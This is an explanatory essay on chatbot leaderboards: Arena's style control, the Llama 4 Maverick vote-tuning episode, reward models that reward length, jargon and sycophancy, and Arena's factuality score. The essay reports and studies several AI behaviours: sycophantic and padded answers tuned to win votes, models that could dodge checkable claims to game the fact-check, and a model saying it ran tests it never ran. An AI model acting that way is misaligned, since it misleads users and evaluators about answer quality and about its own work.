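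In the second round of *RSI Arena*, for example, NVIDIA Instruct and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra had similar adjusted ratings, 1,054 and 1,061, but NVIDIA Instruct was well ahead in raw ratings, 1,134 to 1,041. In 65 extra battles between the two at the end, NVIDIA Instruct won 39, lost 18 and tied 8, a win rate of 66% if ties count as half. The raw ratings imply a rate of about 63%, and the adjusted ratings alone imply 49%.

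The raw ranking is therefore more useful to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes, because they will get the model's style along with its content. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that will set the length and layout of the answers itself, or to a researcher who wants to know whether a new model is more capable or only more elaborate. Even then, it accurately shows how models would rank if their styles matched only if length has the same effect for every model and is not a proxy for something voters rightly value. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, which could test this directly.

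Both rankings also average over people with different tastes. Suppose half of all voters strongly prefer long answers, with a coefficient of 0.6, while the other half slightly prefer short ones, with a coefficient of −0.1. A single coefficient would be about 0.25. For the second group, the adjustment would then deduct points from models that write long answers for an advantage they never had with these voters.

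Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how much users differ. They calculated a separate ranking of the models from the votes of each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts two competitors' ratings after each contest. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

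These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a few dozen votes cannot rank 20 models reliably. In 25 battles, each model appears only two or three times on average. A model with a 100-point lead still loses about 36% of the time, so even a user with perfectly typical tastes would often rank two models in the wrong order.

The gap between the two averages also points to noise, since both come from the same votes. If a model has won its only battle, its Bradley-Terry strength is in principle infinite, while its Elo rating has moved only a little from the starting value. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. They could test this by splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves give similar rankings.

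Users do differ somewhat, as the complaints about length in the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu indicate. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) pools Arena votes, so it needs less information from each person. It treats each vote as a choice of one answer, the other or neither, and estimates how widely users vary in the weight they give to accuracy, style and the model itself. Every answer also has an accuracy score, so length no longer has to serve as a proxy for accuracy, though it may still be a proxy for other qualities, such as completeness.

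## Llama 4 Maverick and training for votes

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on Arena, which was in second place just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score was for an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download.

### From second place to 32nd

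*Llama 4*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says many people found that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended setup. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). One reader's impression, posted in a comment on the blog thezvi, was that it was hard to find an answer that did not open by praising the user's question.

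Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to update its policies and added the released model to the leaderboard, where it was in 32nd place by 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fall looks larger in ranks than in scores because many models had similar scores.

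The two versions were different models, so the gap between 2nd and 32nd place does not measure the effect of style. When The Decoder switched on style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so its length and markdown seem to explain little of the gap. Voters may have liked things that style control did not yet measure, such as emoji and a cheerful tone, and the experimental version fell when Arena added these to style control. Its answers may also have had better content for the kinds of questions people ask on Arena. Meta did not release the experimental version, so outsiders could not test both versions on the same questions.

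Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 on Epoch's capability index at the time of release, so the model was not especially weak.

### Meta's account

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark test questions. He said people were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set up the new models properly.

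In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also argued that many benchmarks are easy to game, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a great model that ranked well below the top. This explanation suits Meta because it attributes the released model's low rank to flaws in the leaderboard. But it is also an admission that a developer can move a model far up the ranking by tuning it to win votes.

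Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

The experimental version's long, cheerful answers are a matter of presentation. Advertising its score while releasing a different version is selective reporting, which would have been misleading even if the experimental version had won all its votes by being more accurate.

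### How training exaggerates a preference

A chatbot can also become wordy or flattering without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose people compare pairs of answers in which one is 20 words longer, and they choose the longer one 56% of the time. The odds are 56 to 44, or 1.27 to one. A reward model that can detect only length, not accuracy, will learn to score the longer answer higher by ln(1.27), or 0.24.

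That summarizes the votes fairly, but the reward model now gives the longer answer the higher score in every pair, including the 44% in which people preferred the shorter one.

Next, the developer trains a chatbot with this reward model. For each prompt, the chatbot writes one answer at its usual length and another with the same information in 20 more words. The longer answer always scores higher, so training increases the usual length. Suppose each round adds 10 words.

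| Rounds of training | Usual length | Predicted share of people who prefer it to a 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 words | 50% |
| 2 | 120 words | 56% |
| 5 | 150 words | 65% |
| 10 | 200 words | 77% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because nobody compared a 200-word answer with a 100-word one. If the extra words are padding, most people may prefer the 100-word answer. The reward model has no data on that comparison, so its score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, which slows the decline but does not correct the reward model's mistake.

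Nobody in this example acted dishonestly. In the Maverick case, Zuckerberg's account suggests that the team did aim for a high rank. Meta outlined in its announcement how it trained the released model but not how it tuned the experimental one, so it is unclear whether a loop like this produced the experimental model's style.

### Length as most of the lesson

The result can be almost as extreme in real training runs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama chatbots on three sets of preferences. To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they compared answers from before and after training within 20-token bands of length. Any improvement within a band must come from something other than writing more.

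They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The target for the WebGPT data was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length earned the maximum of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. Automated judges then compared each trained chatbot's answers with the ones it gave before this training.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
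|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human ratings) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (machine-made preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. There is evidence that this wasn't simply because the automated judges liked long answers. When the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot on WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The chatbot trained with the length formula won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the chatbot had to lengthen its answers with more description.

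The human raters' preference for length was much weaker than the reward model's. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, while the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions usually followed length, whether or not that gave the right answer.

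Removing the length imbalance from the data had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because most of what it had learned was length. Balancing worked well on Stack, perhaps because technical answers give a reward model more to learn from than their length. The chatbot's answers became shorter than before training, at 148 tokens, and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

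These were small models from 2023, and the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Reward models also give too much weight to other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five, using 100 questions for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

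GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original could pick up other changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites a text. Three people judged each pair. The judges were online workers, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and the researchers judged the answers themselves.

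Preference models, meaning reward models and chatbots that act as judges, chose the version with the added feature more than 60% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The differences between features are more informative than the averages:

- Reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time.
- They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people.
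- They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.
- Chatbot judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Raters usually prefer longer answers, but here the extra words were mostly padding, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to lengthen the answer and change nothing else.

The result for structure is some of the best evidence that layout sways people as well as machines, because GPT-4o was told to change only the structure. It also means that the reward models did not overstate the effect of structure.

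The overall disagreement rate of 39.4% is harder to interpret because the human judges often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people flipping coins would average 75% (1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 67%). The judges scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. On these two features, even a perfect reward model could not have reliably predicted the majority's choice in each pair. Agreement was higher for jargon (77%) and highest for vagueness (86%), although the judges of vagueness were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

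The jargon result also suggests that the reward models' mistake came from learning a correlation in their training data without the reason for it. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This may be because answers with technical terms often come from a more knowledgeable writer or a stronger model, and so tend to be more accurate. When GPT-4o added jargon to an answer without adding knowledge, people mostly disliked it.

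### Retraining on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that people had rejected. They further trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature to score the altered answer, such as one with added jargon, below the other answer in the pair.

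Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Choosing the altered answer | Disagreeing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
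| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could easily be due to chance. Still, the slight worsening for structure makes sense, because people and reward models had already agreed that the structured answers were better, and retraining taught the models to mark structure down.

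The correction barely changed the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of how well they pick the better answer. The correction is a promising way to remove preferences that people do not share, but developers first need human judgments to identify those preferences. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it does not show how much a chatbot trained with the corrected models would change.

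### Testing 27 versions in private

A developer can also get a higher score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about two million Arena battles. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for images, while Google had tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer, and they began the study after becoming concerned about how Arena treated their own models.

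Even identical models get different scores, because different voters judge them on different prompts. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error.

The two sides disagreed about the size of this benefit. Singh and colleagues reported gains of 50 to 100 points in simulations with 10 to 20 versions, though their summary and main text give different figures. Arena objected that the spread of scores the researchers chose for the simulation determined the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

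A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. For a model facing equally strong opponents, leaving ties aside, the standard error of the score is about:

(400/ln 10) × 2/√votes

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical versions will on average score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. This advantage fades after release, because new votes are not selected for being favourable.

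But developers rarely test identical versions. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, and the versions scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be chance, but any real difference in voters' preference will last. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model.

That is a good argument if the versions differ in accuracy or usefulness. But if they differ mainly in length and tone, picking the winner selects for presentation, much as a biased reward model would. Selective reporting and presentation then reinforce each other. The scores of the 27 versions are not public, so it is unclear how much Meta gained from either.

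Arena's data can also help developers train for votes more directly. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. Against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, their win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not improved the model's general knowledge. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment does not show a gain in human votes. It also doesn't show whether the win rates rose because the model gave better answers to the kinds of question people ask on Arena or because the judge favored its style.

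### Rules for private testing

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place.

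The researchers want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, to three for instance. Arena planned instead to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would remove most of the advantage from luck, but none of the advantage from a style that voters like. Publishing every score would at least show how many versions a developer had tried and how much better the chosen one scored.

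## Arena's factuality score

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines people's votes with an automated fact-check of the answers, which style control does not include. The ranking covers both ordinary chatbots and those that search the web.

### From claims to a score

The check has four steps:

1. Arena randomly samples battles.
2. It splits both answers into separate claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The US president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
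3. Search agents, which are AI systems that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of claims that have already been verified.
4. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

The last step uses this formula:

outcome for A = 1/(1 + exp(−(A's average − B's average)/T))

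An outcome of 1 means a clear win for A, 0.5 means a tie, and 0 means a clear loss. The constant T determines how much a given gap counts.

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller. Answer A makes five checkable claims, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.30. The doubtful one is about the maximum daily dose. Answer B makes two claims, with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.92, and doesn't mention the dose. The averages are 0.82 and 0.94. If T is 0.05, A's outcome is 1/(1 + exp(0.12/0.05)), or about 0.08.

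This is close to a total loss for having one doubtful claim in five. Arena's actual T may also produce severe penalties, because Arena chose it to make factuality outcomes vary as much as votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so many factuality outcomes must also be close to 0 or 1.

Some answers contain nothing to check, such as a poem or a refusal. Arena has a rule for these:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
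|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the gap between the averages |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither | The battle counts only as a vote |

An answer without checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality, which can have odd results. A's claims are mostly true, so A would tie with B if B had no checkable claims, but A loses badly when B has two well-supported ones.

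Arena then fits one Bradley-Terry strength per model to the votes and the factuality outcomes together. Apart from a small penalty on extreme strengths, the fit minimises:

(1 − w) × misfit to votes + w × misfit to factuality outcomes

The misfit is smaller when the strengths make the recorded results more probable. The factuality weight, w, is 25% by default. Suppose there are only two models, and the first wins 60% of the votes but has an average factuality outcome of 0.40. If each misfit is an average over its own battles, the fitted chance that the first model wins is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.55. The first model's lead falls from 70 points to 35.

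Arena expects the votes to stop models from avoiding claims. The first model could raise its factuality outcome to at least 0.50 by making no checkable claims, which would add 0.025 to its fitted chance of winning. Losing 3.3 percentage points of its votes would cancel that gain. Constant evasion would probably lose it more votes than that, but users might not notice if a model left out only its riskiest claims.

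### What the first two million claims showed

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from roughly 130,000 text battles, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 battles in its search section. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles.

About 87% of the claims in text answers were true, compared with 89% in search answers. Text answers averaged five claims, about 0.65 of them false, and search answers averaged nearly ten, about 1.1 of them false. Arena automatically sends questions that seem to need the web to its search section. The models there therefore face different questions, so the similar rates don't mean that searching barely helps.

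Giving factuality more weight raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models or left them about the same. Scores for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, while those for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Scores for most open models also fell. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models had steadily improved in factuality while also gaining in votes. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series.

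Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote-based scores and their factuality scores. This partly explains why most of the top models lost points as the factuality weight increased. When two measures are weakly related, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other. A popular model can therefore fall in the combined ranking without being unusually inaccurate.

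### Why the correlation does not measure deception

The weak correlation does not show how much style misled voters, because even voters who spotted every error would sometimes have good reason to choose a less accurate answer. For example, a refusal contains no false claims, but most people would rather have a useful answer with a minor mistake.

A correlation between models' average scores is also weak evidence of how people choose between two particular answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* used a language model to score the accuracy of both answers from 0 to 10 in 128,317 Arena battles. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in these scores, and the rest was between answers from the same model.

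In individual battles, accuracy affected votes more than any other feature the researchers measured. They estimated that an average user would choose an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time if style and model were the same. The user would choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time. Voters therefore mostly rejected badly wrong answers, but extra length could outweigh a smaller error.

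The advantage of a perfect answer over one scored 7 also fell from 57% to 54% on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers were more likely to win (one standard deviation above average on the researchers' scale). Layout may distract people from errors, or small errors may matter less on these prompts.

The researchers estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. Some of these users may have been responding to accuracy that the automated judge missed.

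A more direct test would have people vote, show them the errors in each answer, and let them vote again. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did something similar by telling participants whether a chatbot's answer had been right. Their willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after incorrect ones. People seem to care a lot about errors once they know about them, although some participants may have felt obliged to give a low rating after the researchers called an answer wrong.

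### Arena's case for checking claims

Arena argues that rewarding style is fine, because good formatting and prose help a chatbot communicate, but it worries that an attractive answer may hide errors. Style control deals with this only indirectly, while a factual check penalises the errors themselves. Arena adds that people increasingly ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, and that models are becoming better than people at checking facts.

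There is good evidence that readers miss errors, as the crowd workers did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 ordinary conversations, in which nine of the 12 answers with factual claims contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

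The two corrections can also penalize different models. Style control pushed Mistral Medium far down the Compar:IA ranking, but on Arena, Mistral Medium 3.5 was one of the few open models that did not lose points when factuality counted for more. The two sites have different users and may have tested different versions, so this is only weak evidence that heavily formatted answers can also be accurate.

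Arena's argument is convincing for factual errors, but presentation can hide other faults too. Votes still have 75% of the weight, so padded or flattering answers can still win if they contain nothing false. A true claim also passes even if the page cited for it is irrelevant.

The check also misses some things a model might make up. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it ran tests when it never did. Web searches cannot settle such a claim. The researchers who fact-checked the 50 conversations found two similar cases, in which a chatbot said it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to.

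### What an average leaves out

The average gives every claim equal weight. In the painkiller example, answer A's result would be the same if the doubtful claim were about the year the drug went on sale instead of the maximum dose. Answer B is not penalized for leaving out the dose, although the user may have needed it.

A model can also improve its average without correcting anything. If answer A added five obvious facts, each with a probability of 0.99, its average would rise from 0.82 to about 0.91 and its outcome from 0.08 to 0.33. The advice about the dose would be just as doubtful and harder to find. A ranking meant to catch errors in attractive answers could therefore reward padding. Arena could reduce this problem by weighting claims by importance, but someone would have to judge which claims matter most.

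### How far to trust the checker

Arena counts a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it, but those sources can be wrong. Some of the errors in the 50 fact-checked conversations were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. A search agent could easily find several credible sources for such a figure.

Precise facts can also be out of date or depend on a definition. On its help page, Arena gives the Eiffel Tower being 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that height since it got a new antenna in 2022. Arena also admits there that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

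Automated judges often give the same answer different accuracy scores. In the study of 128,317 battles, the researchers had a second language model rescore some answers. When they grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the two models' scores matched for about 81% of answers. Most high scores matched, but middle scores, where a checker would be most useful, often did not. Arena uses several verifiers for each claim, which should reduce random mistakes but not mistakes that all the verifiers share.

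The reported rates can also depend on how researchers treat borderline claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) scored 12,681 chatbot claims automatically and counted those above 50 out of 100 as accurate. This gave an error rate of 4.3%, but more than half of the claims counted as errors had scored exactly 50. Counting these as accurate would have reduced the rate to 2.1%. Arena mostly avoids this problem by comparing average probabilities, but it still has to class an answer's claims as true or false overall when the other answer makes no claims.

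Calibration helps, but estimates that are accurate on average can still be too harsh in one field and too lenient in another. Arena found that models were most factual in mathematics and least factual in law and government. Models may make more mistakes about law, or the search agents may find legal claims harder to confirm.

The checkers might also favour some developers. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models judging answers choose their own 70% more often than people choose those same answers. Checking one claim against web pages is less prone to this bias than choosing between whole answers, but Arena could still test for it by having models from different developers check the same claims.

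### The choice of weight

Arena describes the 25% weight on factuality as a balance between accuracy and human preference. At 100%, a short answer with nothing false in it would score higher than a much more helpful one that was 90% true. Arena thinks people would want that only when the stakes were extremely high. Someone asking about drug interactions may want more weight on factuality than someone planning a weekend away. Users can't change the weight on the leaderboard, but Arena has published charts of how each model's score varies with it.

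Arena says the default weight makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to reach the top. This is plausible because the leading models are close in votes. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon 1527 to 1520 in mid-November. A 7-point lead corresponds to about 51% of the votes between them. Using the arithmetic from the two-model example, an average factuality outcome of 0.47 would be enough to erase that lead. A model that won 60% of votes would lose its lead only if its average outcome fell to 0.20.

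Because of the same sensitivity, small errors in the checking could change the order at the top. The factuality results are also less certain than the votes when fewer battles have been checked, so margins of error tend to widen as the weight on factuality increases.

### Still optional in late 2026

Arena launched the factuality ranking as an option users have to switch on, and it still seemed to be one in late November 2026. Arena had recorded no change to the default in its leaderboard updates by 26 October, and its *Product Changelog* had no further entry on factuality by 27 October. On 23 November, IT之家 still described the rankings as based on anonymous votes and as a reflection of users' preferences, not a test of ability.

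The launch findings cover older models. Arena has since added Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and several Gemini 4 models to its text leaderboard, so the patterns by developer may have changed.

No outside group seems to have published an evaluation of the factuality score. The study of 128,317 battles comes closest, but it used its own accuracy judge and did not test Arena's search agents. Independent researchers could test the score by having specialists check a random sample of claims without knowing which model made them or what probability the agents had given.
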